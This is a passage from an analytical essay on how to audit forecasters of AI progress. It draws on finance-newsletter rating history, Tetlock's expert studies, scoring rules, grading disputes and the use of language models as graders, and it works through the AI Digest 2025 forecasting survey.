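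People can also be punished in hindsight for failing to warn of a danger. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A forecaster who expects this kind of treatment has reason to warn too often.

But audiences aren't always wrong to favour boldness. In McKenzie and Amin's experiments, people compared competing forecasters and scientific theories, and often thought a wrong bold prediction was better support than a correct timid one. McKenzie and Amin defend this on Bayesian grounds, arguing that rare events carry more information.

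Rewarding boldness could be reasonable. Suppose the best AI model scores 20% on a benchmark and most people expect about 25% by the end of the year. One forecaster predicts 70%, another predicts "more than 20%", and the result is 65%. A hit rate would count the first prediction as a miss and the second as a hit, although the first was far more useful. Scoring the size of the error would fix this, since the first forecaster was off by five points and most people were off by about 40.

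### Followers and skill on StockTwits

The experiments can't show whom people follow when they have real money at stake. Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues studied this in *Finfluencers* (2024), using posts from StockTwits, a social media platform for discussing stocks. They examined 72 million posts by more than 29,000 accounts, which they call finfluencers (financial influencers).

Software from the data company Bloomberg labelled each post as positive, negative or neutral about a stock. Kakhbod and colleagues measured the stock's return over the next 20 trading days, minus the return predicted by its exposure to common risks. A positive post's score was that return, and a negative post's score was its opposite. An account's measured skill was the average score of its posts. Luck made this measure very noisy. The average account scored −0.67% a month, while the typical standard error for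 a single account was nearly 3%.

Kakhbod and colleagues dealt with this by using a mixture model, which treats the accounts as a blend of several groups and estimates the size of each. It assumes that

measured skill = true skill + luck

Each account belongs to one of three groups, with true skill above zero, exactly zero or below zero. Luck follows a bell curve that is wider for accounts with noisier results. The model finds the group sizes and typical skill levels that would make the measured results most likely.

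The study classed 28% of the accounts as skilled, 17% as unskilled and 55% as "antiskilled", meaning that their followers would do worse than chance. The skilled group's advice beat comparable investments by up to 2.6% a month, and the antiskilled group's trailed them by 2.3%. The antiskilled accounts did so badly partly because they tended to chase returns, praising stocks that had just gone up. They also posted most actively around price peaks.

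The model is much better at estimating the size of each group than at identifying who belongs to it. Less than 3% of the accounts were unambiguously skilled. Putting each account in its most likely group gives 20% skilled, 1% unskilled and 79% antiskilled, which is quite different from the model's own estimates of the group sizes. Most of the antiskilled accounts lost only a little over 1% a month, so their individual records are hard to distinguish from bad luck. An auditor could use a similar model to estimate how many AI forecasters are skilled, but shouldn't use it to call a particular person antiskilled.

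Kakhbod and colleagues found that accounts with more followers were less likely to be skilled. They counted followers after the last post in their sample, so people joining during a lucky streak doesn't fully explain the result. Frequent posters were also less likely to be skilled, by about three percentage points for every tenfold increase in posts, and so were accounts with a larger share of positive posts. Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026) attributes popularity mostly to frequent, entertaining engagement.

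In this study, the popular accounts were persistently optimistic and often followed the mood of the crowd. The skilled ones were usually neutral, expressed a strong view only occasionally, and were slightly more likely to go against recent price movements. Popularity had more to do with constant, optimistic posting than with defying the consensus, so the study is not quite evidence that audiences reward boldness.

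Platforms that screen their authors seem to do better. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dim, which found that 56% of the authors on Seeking Alpha, a site with editorial standards, correctly predicted stock returns. Editing may be part of the reason, but people who write whole articles probably differ from people who post a sentence about a stock. Dim also used a different mixture model, which Kakhbod and colleagues think would misclassify many StockTwits accounts. Another study they cite found that StockTwits users outperformed Seeking Alpha's authors, so the comparison isn't settled.

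### Experts in the limelight

Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern among political experts, in a project that collected thousands of predictions over about 20 years. In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, he wrote that the media often favour bad ideas, and that pundits who predict booms or doom over-claim most reliably. The New Atlantis quotes his finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

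Experts who hedge tend to get less media attention, but the relationship isn't very strong. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) reports that experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation means that this style of thinking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in media prominence. Tetlock thinks causation runs both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. Journal of Accountancy puts the result more bluntly, reporting that experts whom the media sought out made worse forecasts than their colleagues, but the two correlations don't establish that by themselves because they are about style, not accuracy.

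In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock contrasted "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many. He said hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the experts who made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that they did clearly worse on average. Denrell and Fang describe the same pattern, though Tetlock's study was much larger and covered a different kind of expert.

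### Standing out and staying close

Forecasters can have reasons other than overconfidence to make bold forecasts. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that economists with identical beliefs could still have good reasons to publish different forecasts. They assumed that some users follow forecasters' accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. An economist who gives the same forecast as everyone else shares the publicity if it proves right.

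Laster and colleagues describe the trade-off in an earlier version of the paper:

expected pay = base pay − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x) / n(x)

Here x is the published forecast, μ is the economist's honest best estimate, f(x) is the chance that x turns out exactly right, and n(x) is the number of people who forecast it. P is the value of the publicity. The employer's priorities determine s, the weight on accuracy, and b, the weight on publicity.

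Suppose forecasters care only about publicity, which is worth 100 in total and is split equally among those who turn out to be right. Ten economists agree that growth has a 30% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 3%. If all ten forecast 2%, each can expect 50 / 10 = 5. An economist who alone switched to 1% could expect 30. Economists will keep switching until three forecast 1%, five forecast 2% and two forecast 3%, when each can expect 10. A reader would see ten experts disagreeing, though they all hold the same view. The average of their forecasts is 1.9%, which is also the honest best estimate.

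If the model is right, the forecasters who most need publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who had their own services to sell, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Economists at industrial companies, who mainly advised their employers, differed by 0.37 points. The independents also had the largest errors. These results fit the model, but the independents might instead have been more overconfident or had worse information. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect.

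Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it in the first half and ten in the second, but none beat it in both.

Laster and colleagues also discuss what they call the Rolodex hypothesis, in which a perennial bull or bear gets attention whether or not the forecasts come true, because journalists who want a pessimist, for example, already know whom to call. In their own model, by contrast, a bold forecaster has to be right now and then.

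Other incentives push forecasters towards the consensus. Graham (1999), in *Herding among Investment Newsletters*, found that newsletter editors were more likely to copy the recommendation of Value Line, a widely read investment service, if they had a high reputation or low ability. Editors with a high reputation have more to lose by being wrong alone, and those with low ability lose little by setting aside their own judgment. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat either agreement or disagreement with the consensus as a sign of good judgment.

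### Bold forecasts about AI

None of these studies covered people who predict AI progress, so applying their findings to AI forecasters is an extrapolation. A direct test would compare the accuracy of a fixed list of AI forecasters with the size of their audiences, but nobody has kept the records this requires.

The indirect evidence that audiences reward boldness is weak. AI Impacts found that public statements often gave earlier dates for human-level AI than surveys did. This would happen if bold forecasters got more attention, but also if they were keener to speak. The newspapers that confused the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a median may have been careless. Amodei's prediction about code became famous, but much of the attention was critical, so fame isn't always a reward. When most people expect rapid progress, predicting that AI will stall is also bold and can attract an audience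 too.

The consensus on AI progress has often been too low, which is a good reason not to be too suspicious of bold forecasts. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel was surprised within weeks, and some median forecasts in the 2025 AI survey were also too low. Anyone who expected much faster progress on these measures would have looked extreme beforehand, and an auditor who penalised distance from the consensus would have given worse scores to the people who were right.

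Denrell says that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". That claim is too strong if some forecasters know more than others. Suppose a third economist in the earlier example reads a survey with a quarter as much noise and allows for it correctly. This economist makes 33 extreme calls in 1,000 forecasts and gets 24 right, with a mean squared error of only 0.2. If the three types are equally common, the chance that a correct extreme call came from the credulous economist falls from 84% to 52%.

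AI forecasting probably includes people like this, since some forecasters have seen models that the public hasn't. But the consensus isn't reliably too low, and bold forecasters have often expected too much. Most of the failed predictions on Taylor's list for 2025 were too optimistic about AI. So an auditor shouldn't give bold forecasters a bonus either.

### Paying for boldness only when it is justified

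A proper score measured against the crowd needs no special rule for bold forecasts. The peer score is 100 × ln(p/g), where p and g are the probabilities that the forecaster and the crowd gave to the actual outcome. Someone who says 40% when the crowd says 5% gains 208 points if the event happens and loses 46 if it doesn't, so about four and a half false alarms cancel one success.

The table shows how the 40% forecaster would do on 100 such events, depending on how many of them happened.

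| Events that happened | Crowd's Brier score | 40% forecaster's Brier score | 40% forecaster's average points against the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.170 | −33 |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.180 | −21 |
| 20 | 0.183 | 0.200 | +5 |
| 40 | 0.363 | 0.240 | +56 |

If five of the events happen, the boldness was unjustified and the forecaster loses heavily. If 40 happen, the crowd was badly wrong and the forecaster gets a large reward for saying so. The forecaster outscores the crowd once more than about 18% of the events happen, even though a forecast of 40% would still be too high at that rate.

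The two scores disagree when 20 events happen, because the log score penalises the crowd more for giving those events only a 5% chance.

This kind of score also shows when a famous prediction wasn't bold. Nate Silver correctly called all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election, which many people treated as remarkable. Denrell points out that Silver's predictions were mostly the same as other people's, but more precise. He would have earned a small positive score on most states, which is about what he deserved.

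An auditor might want to give extreme outcomes extra weight, but Lerch and colleagues explain that this is safe only with scoring rules designed for it. For a forecast of next year's best benchmark score, for example, the auditor could add up the errors in the forecaster's probabilities only for thresholds above 90%. The auditor should do this for every forecast, whether or not the best score ends up above 90%. Lerch and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the ordinary log score for testing whether one forecaster is better than another, so the weighted score is best reported as an extra column.

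One bold call is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, whatever the scoring rule. A forecaster whose only prediction gave a 40% chance to an event that then happened has 208 points, but may just have been lucky. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious fix for single-number forecasts, which is another reason to ask forecasters for probabilities.

### Every extreme call beside its failures

Readers will still remember the spectacular hits, so the auditor should make it hard to see them without the misses. Each forecaster's page could list all their extreme calls in a table. The auditor would need to define "extreme" in advance, perhaps as odds at least four times higher or lower than the crowd's on the same date. That definition would cover sceptics as well as enthusiasts. Here is how the table might look for three imaginary forecasters.

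| Forecaster | Usual forecast | Crowd's forecast | Extreme calls | Events expected by forecaster | Events expected by crowd | Events that happened | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | 40% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 5 | 5 | −33 |
| Enthusiast | 50% | 15% | 20 | 10 | 3 | 9 | +25 |
| Sceptic | 10% | 50% | 20 | 2 | 10 | 4 | +15 |

The alarmist can point to five events that almost nobody else predicted, and the table shows what it took to get them right. The enthusiast and the sceptic both made bold forecasts, in opposite directions, and were mostly justified. Their records are still short, and one breakthrough could account for several of the enthusiast's nine events, so the points need a margin of error.

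The page should also list extreme forecasts that haven't resolved yet. If a forecaster gave a date or a number without a probability, the auditor can list it next to the crowd's figure and the outcome, but not score it.

Audiences might not use such a table. Kakhbod and colleagues found that StockTwits users could have identified skilled accounts, though imperfectly, from how often the accounts posted and what they said, but mostly didn't. In simulations, however, new followers shifted towards the better accounts when the platform itself tracked quality. This result comes from a model, not a trial, but it suggests putting the record where people already read the predictions rather than on a separate website.

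## Who grades, who pays and how forecasters respond

Keeping such tables up to date takes years of dull work, and someone has to pay for it. The Hulbert Financial Digest did so for 36 years before its owner decided it wasn't worth the money.

### How the Digest closed

Hulbert launched the Digest in 1980 with money from two backers, one of whom, Bill Bonner, also published newsletters. By 1985 it had 14,000 subscribers. CBS MarketWatch bought it in 2002, and Dow Jones bought MarketWatch in 2005, according to Hulbert Ratings, the Digest's successor. Near the end of the Digest's run, Hulbert and four analysts were still subscribing to newsletters anonymously and logging the updates that editors sent between issues.

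Dow Jones closed the Hulbert Financial Digest (HFD) at the end of January 2016. Hulbert told Kiplinger that the company "didn't see HFD as a profitable business", and in his last issue he suggested that the Digest seemed less needed now that data was so abundant. Another likely problem is that ratings are hard to sell once journalists can repeat them. Kiplinger's article on the closure gave readers the returns of several top newsletters for free.

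Hulbert continued the records, but newsletters now pay to be audited, and all pay the same fee, as Hulbert Ratings' *How We Calculate Newsletters’ Track Records* explains. No editor can pay extra in the hope of a kinder grade, but one who expects a poor grade can avoid the audit by not paying.

The effect on the sample seems to have been large. Hulbert Ratings' *Performance through 1-31-2026 from when Hulbert began tracking newsletter* (2026) covers 13 newsletters, whereas the Digest tracked 160 in 1998. Seven of the 13 have beaten the Wilshire 5000, an index of the whole American stock market, since Hulbert began tracking them, while fewer than 10% of the advisers with complete data beat the index over the Digest's lifetime.

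Newsletter editors probably haven't become that much better. Seven of the eight records that began before 2000 beat the index, but none of the five newer ones did. We should expect roughly this pattern if an established newsletter keeps paying only when its record is worth advertising, while a new one has to pay before it knows how it will do. Luck could explain some of the difference, and the newer letters had to beat a market that rose 14% to 22% a year. Still, we can't use seven out of 13 to estimate how newsletters in general perform.

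An AI audit that charged forecasters would have the same problem, probably worse, because the head of an AI laboratory doesn't need a good forecasting grade to sell anything. Forecasters shouldn't be able to choose whether they are on the list.

### Why regulators didn't do it

American law left this work to private auditors. Christopher Lowe was a New Jersey investment adviser who had pleaded guilty to grand larceny. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked his registration in 1981 and sued to stop his newsletter, but Lowe kept publishing, Time reported. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8 to 0 in his favor.

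The case depended on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which requires advisers to register but excludes publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Justice John Paul Stevens read the Act as covering only person-to-person advice, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission (1985)*. The Act therefore does not cover a newsletter that gives every subscriber the same advice.

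The SEC's *Investor Alert* (2014) warns that some people use newsletters to deceive investors. But an honest editor who is usually wrong isn't committing fraud, and no agency was responsible for telling subscribers about his errors. People who make honest but bad predictions about AI are in much the same position.

### What commentators said about their grades

CXO Advisory took no payments from the commentators it graded. A few offered access to their private forecasts, but the graders didn't use them because readers couldn't have checked the results. Several commentators objected to their grades, and CXO Advisory published the correspondence.

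Robert McHugh was the angriest. He called his 2006 review "garbage" and threatened to sue, arguing that his free commentaries contained "risk analysis" and no forecasts. LeCompte replied in *Robert McHugh Objects to Our Evaluation of His Commentaries* that nobody can assess a risk without looking ahead, and that many of the commentaries gave a fairly specific outlook for the market. He also asked McHugh to name specific errors. McHugh instead cited four trades from 2007, with returns of 33% to 103%, as proof that the grades on 93 commentaries were wrong.

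LeCompte had the stronger argument, but McHugh's distinction is sometimes real, especially with AI. Someone who warns that AI could help terrorists build a weapon hasn't predicted that it will. An auditor should score a warning only if its author says how likely the event is.

Tim Wood objected that his free articles were "teasers" and that his paying subscribers got much better analysis. He sent 18 emails from happy customers as evidence. CXO Advisory's *Reclama from Tim Wood* disregards them because Wood had picked them and nobody knew how the subscribers had judged his accuracy. CXO Advisory concedes that private forecasts may be better than public ones. But readers would have to pay for years to find out, and an audit of public forecasts should be based on what the public heard. Auditors should likewise score the head of an AI laboratory on public forecasts, even if he or she says that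 colleagues get more careful ones in private.

Jack Schannep's appeals were more useful. In 2005 he asked LeCompte to change about six minuses to pluses, which would have raised his score from 60% to 80%. LeCompte changed one in *Reclama from Jack Schannep*. While checking, LeCompte found a forecast he had forgotten to grade and marked it wrong. The score rose to 61%. The next year Schannep complained that a five-day horizon made no sense for a monthly letter. LeCompte said he hadn't been using the five-day returns, but he added a six-month horizon and reviewed all of Schannep's forecasts again. The score rose to 62%.

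Reviewing everything was the right response, because forecasters rarely appeal against a grade that is too generous. Suppose a forecaster gets 50 of 100 calls right, and the grader makes ten mistakes, five in each direction. The mistakes cancel out, so the score is still 50%. If the forecaster then successfully appeals the five harsh mistakes, the score rises to 55%, which is too high even though every appeal was justified.

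### Kurzweil's grades for himself

The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions about 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 108 predictions in an early tally, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and 147 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010).

To get a second opinion on Kurzweil's predictions, Stuart Armstrong split them into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and had nine volunteers grade as many as they could, in random order. A separate group of volunteers on the site Youtopia also graded them. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 people and 105 statements about 2019.

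| Graders | Predictions for | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first tally | 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Much of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and counted this as correct because manufacturers of some image sensors and other devices stacked their circuits. He had also predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and pointed out that he never said they would be common. His category "essentially correct" covers predictions he expected to come true within a few years.

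Kurzweil fairly complains that some of his critics list his failures and skip the rest. Armstrong's method avoids this by grading every prediction. But outside graders make mistakes too. A volunteer who has never heard of a product may conclude that it doesn't exist, and the two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points on the same book. It seems best to let forecasters submit evidence about what happened and have outsiders decide whether it fits the prediction's wording.

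Kurzweil isn't unusual among futurists in rating his own forecasts highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Andy Hines rates 66% of his own group's forecasts correct and another 22% "essentially correct". But people can also grade themselves strictly. The State of AI Report gave full marks to only 48% of its own forecasts. Outsiders can be too lenient as well, as the AI Prophecy Index was in its two doubtful verdicts.

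### Using language models as graders

CXO Advisory now uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to score how bullish each commentator is from 0 to 100, which is close to what Cowles's two readers did by hand. An audit of AI-progress forecasters could save far more labour by having models find predictions, fill in the coding sheet and check the outcomes. Recent studies suggest that models are good at some of these jobs and bad at others.

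Language models do well when they answer a narrow question about one sentence. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to pick out news sentences that cited prediction-market odds, and a human annotator agreed with 98.7% of its picks. The check covered only sentences that the model or the search had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many such sentences the model missed.

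Models do much worse at pulling several details out of a whole article. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) includes a human review of 20 news articles about the Australian electricity market. In 17 of them, the model had extracted at least one detail that the article didn't support. It got the time of the event wrong in 23 of 65 statements. An auditor who got forecast deadlines wrong that often would produce unreliable scores.

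Human checkers are imperfect too. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked a model's reading of 198 passages from stock analysts' reports. One student judged 79% of the readings entirely correct, and the other 92%. Both approved 73% of them, which is what we would expect if their verdicts were unrelated (0.79 × 0.92 = 0.73).

The best evidence on checking outcomes comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them months later. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors, which implies an error rate of about 5%, probably between 2% and 10%. The expert took 13 minutes per question, so doing all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

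That error rate would have little effect on a forecaster's score. If errors are equally likely in both directions, someone who is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 68% of the time. But these questions were unusually clear. The models had drafted 14,073, and only those with top ratings for clarity were kept. Three of the 100 questions in the sample still had no valid answer, and the system identified only one of them. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, which did most of the resolving, tended not to throw questions out. This would be a serious fault in a grader of public statements, because many of them should get no grade.

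None of these studies tested models on loose remarks in interviews. Until someone does, an auditor could use a model to find possible predictions and have people confirm each quotation, deadline and "can't be graded" label. People should also read a few full transcripts without the model's help, to find out what it misses. The auditor should run the model soon after a statement comes out, and without web access, because a newer model's training data may include the outcome.

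### When a laboratory's model grades its own boss

Some of the forecasters lead the companies that make language models. If Claude grades predictions by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, it is grading the head of the company that trained it and the head of a rival. It could favor Amodei, or it could be too harsh on him if the company trained it too hard to look neutral. Claude gave Amodei's prediction about code an F, but one harsh grade isn't enough to tell whether it is biased.

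The choice of grading model can change a result. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic tested several companies' models for political even-handedness and gave its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. Their grades differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of polite answers that didn't engage with the request, while Claude marked them down. This looks more like a difference in standards than favouritism, but Llama 4's score still depended on which model graded it.

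An auditor should therefore never rely on one company's model to grade that company's leaders or their competitors. Two models from different companies could grade each prediction, with a person deciding when they disagree. The auditor can also test for favouritism by swapping the names, putting Amodei's words under Altman's name and vice versa, and checking whether the grades change. The model may recognise a famous quotation, so the test works better on obscure ones.

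### How forecasters could game the score

Forecasters who know that someone is grading them may predict less. Someone who gets eight of their first ten predictions right could stop there and keep the 80% score. CXO Advisory gives no grade to anyone with fewer than 20 counted calls, which helps but doesn't stop people from quitting after the 20th. A better remedy is to put the same questions to everyone and divide each person's total points against the crowd by the number of questions asked. Someone who averages +40 points on five of 50 questions and skips the rest then scores +4, while someone who averages +10 on all 50 scores +10. This penalizes specialists, so the auditor should also publish scores by topic.

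Forecasters could also pick easier predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. These were two separate statements on Armstrong's list, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. A forecaster could add any number of safe claims like the second. Scoring against the crowd removes most of the benefit of adding them. Giving 99% to something that the crowd puts at 98% earns one point if it happens and loses 69 points if it doesn't.

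Other forecasters may respond by wording their predictions more vaguely. A fixed rule for interpreting ambiguous advice, like Hulbert's, at least stops them from choosing the more flattering interpretation later. An AI auditor could send each forecaster its interpretation of a prediction and allow two weeks for corrections before making it final. Statements too vague to interpret fairly would still count towards the published share of ungradeable statements.

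A forecaster can spread contradictory predictions over several accounts and advertise the one that does best. Hulbert's composite ranking guards against the same trick by newsletters by combining a letter's portfolios, including those that Hulbert Ratings no longer tracks. For example, the six current portfolios of NoLoad FundX have returned between 4.5% and 13.8% a year over different periods, and the letter's overall figure is 12.2%. An auditor of AI forecasters could give each person or organisation a single record. If two of their accounts gave an event 90% and 10%, the record would show 50%. The auditor won't be able to link anonymous accounts to their owners, but scores start at enrolment, so a lucky account at least gets no credit for its earlier predictions.

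Laboratory heads can also make their own predictions come true. A chief executive who predicts a product by June can release it unfinished to meet the date. It would be sensible to list predictions about a forecaster's own company separately.

### Appeals, corrections and funding

An appeal should have to identify a specific error and be filed within a month or so of the grade. Someone other than the original grader should decide it, using only what was public. For every miss a forecaster contests, the reviewer should also recheck one of that forecaster's hits, chosen at random. If an appeal leads to a new rule, such as a longer horizon for monthly writers, the rule should apply to everyone in the same position. The grader should publish both sides of the correspondence, as CXO Advisory did.

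The auditor will make mistakes too, and even small ones can damage an audit. An editor at IEEE Spectrum added the word "foolproof" to the article on Kurzweil after its author had approved the text. Kurzweil opened his rebuttal with that word and emphasized it. An auditor should keep a dated list of corrections, with the old grade next to the new one. The data should also be free for anyone to download, so that outsiders can regrade the predictions under other rules, as Bailey and colleagues did with CXO Advisory's data.

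Funding is the hardest part. Readers' subscriptions weren't enough to keep the Digest going, and fees from forecasters distort the sample of who gets graded. AI companies shouldn't pay because they have a conflict of interest. That leaves foundations and individual donors, many of whom have strong views about how fast AI is progressing. It would help to take money from donors who disagree with each other, publish their names and give them no say over the grades. Graders shouldn't bet on questions they will resolve.

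An audit need not be expensive. If 110 forecasters made 20 gradable predictions each, and each outcome took 13 minutes to check, the checking would take about 480 hours, or three months of full-time work for one person. Finding and coding the predictions would probably take longer. Donors should commit the money for a fixed term, perhaps ten years, before the first grades are published, so that nobody can end the audit because they dislike the results.

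## The whole procedure applied to a year of AI forecasts

In late 2024 AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey close to what an auditor would design. It collected answers to the same 11 questions about 2025 from 421 people over about seven weeks, and published the results after the year ended. Ajeya Cotra, one of the respondents, came third and has since published forecasts for 2026. This is enough material to run the procedure from enrolment to a published score, first for the group and then for Cotra.

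### Who answered

Respondents signed themselves up, mostly after seeing AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%. The median answer therefore reflects the views of people close to the AI safety community, a narrower group than informed people in general.

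AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* promised to keep answers private by default and to consider people for a leaderboard if they "score well". A leaderboard of only good scorers would have had severe survivorship bias, but the final one ranked 413 people, with scores from about 2 down to −6, so it includes people who scored badly. Most of them are anonymous, so an auditor can follow only those who gave their names.

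All the questions were optional. The first drew 380 answers and the last two drew 317 each, so the medians come from slightly different groups.

Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that he also took part, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. This was considerate, but he still knew his own forecasts and worked with several other respondents, so an outside grader would have been better.

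### The median forecast and the outcome

Seven of the questions had numerical answers. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, where the starting code scores 0 and an engineer's reference solution scores 1. Revenue is the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem. The last column gives the median forecast's skill score against a forecast of no change.

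| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
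| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on six of the seven questions. The average of the seven skill scores would still be −0.35, because public concern hardly moved, so any sizeable error on that question is enormous relative to the error of the no-change forecast. Averaging across the questions would require putting the errors on a common scale first.

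The crowd's apparent success on FrontierMath probably owes a lot to luck. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, with a score of about 24%. Epoch AI puts the median before the announcement around 30% below the outcome and the median afterwards around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, since *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) notes that o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median. So the early group expected roughly 11% and the late group roughly 51%. Neither median was especially close, but the combined median fell near 40.7% because about a third of the respondents answered early. If a different share of the same people had answered before the announcement, the crowd forecast would have been different. An auditor should score the two groups separately and compare each forecaster with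 others who had similar information.

The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, and later learned that a US government institute had measured 45%. The baseline should stay at 35% because forecasters saw that figure, but the error may partly explain why their median forecast was 20 points too low.

Respondents could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The share that did contain it varied from 58% on revenue to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. Across all seven questions, about 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome. That is close to the 80% expected of a calibrated group, but the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, and the surprise on revenue accounts for nearly a quarter of the misses.

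### Adding a trend

Only two of the questions came with enough history in the survey's own background notes to draw a trend.

On OSWorld, the first benchmark, the best score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year. A straight line through those points reaches 43% a year later. An S-shaped curve, which suits a percentage better because it can't pass 100%, reaches about 54%. The median forecast of 60% was closer to the outcome than either, with a skill of 0.58 against the line and 0.34 against the curve.

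The trend predicted revenue better than the median forecast did. According to the notes, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024. If it kept multiplying by 2.25 every eight months, it would reach $18.2 billion by December 2025. Anthropic's had grown from $100 million to a projected $1 billion in 15 months, and would reach $6.3 billion by December 2025 if it continued at that pace. With xAI held at $100 million, the total is $24.6 billion, and the median forecast's skill against it is −1.5.

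Respondents seem to have used a simpler method. Many of those who explained their reasoning applied growth of two to three times a year to a total in which OpenAI's figure was already four months old. Growth of 3.5 times a year, which Cotra had heard from other sources, would have given about $16.5 billion, almost the same as the median. The company-by-company line is easy to favour now that the outcome is known, but the auditor would have had to choose between it and the 3.5-times line in December 2024.

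*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates performance on three of the other benchmarks, SWE-bench, Cybench and RE-Bench. It gives separate forecasts for AI systems whose tools and prompts have had little work and for those that have had a lot. It came out in February 2025, after the survey had closed, so an auditor could use its method but would have to rerun it on data from before the survey.

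### Void and revised outcomes

The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how the company tracks dangerous abilities in its models. Respondents gave a median of 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, 40% for persuasion and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from the framework, and the organisers resolved the other three as yes. The Brier score on those three is

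(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.2575

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time.

Almost all of the damage to the score comes from the CBRN question, whose resolution is open to dispute. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and the new version tracks biological and chemical abilities differently. The next month, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous. The final results list it as a yes because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

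| How the CBRN question resolves | Median's Brier score |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.26 |
| Void | 0.14 |
| No | 0.12 |

So the same forecasts score either a little worse than coin-flipping or much better, depending on how this question is resolved. It asked what score OpenAI would *report* on CBRN, and OpenAI had stopped reporting one, so voiding the question seems closer to its wording. Resolving it as yes would be just as defensible if the organisers had written beforehand that a successor category counts. They could not fairly decide that after seeing which way the evidence pointed, because by then each choice helped some respondents and hurt others.

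Several benchmark questions also resolved on something slightly different from what was asked. The RE-Bench question was about seven tasks, but the winning score covers five. On Cybench, Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and its model solved 32, so its score on all 40 would be between 80% and 82.5%. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of them depend on live web pages. The grades still have value, but an error of a point or two on these questions is too small to interpret.

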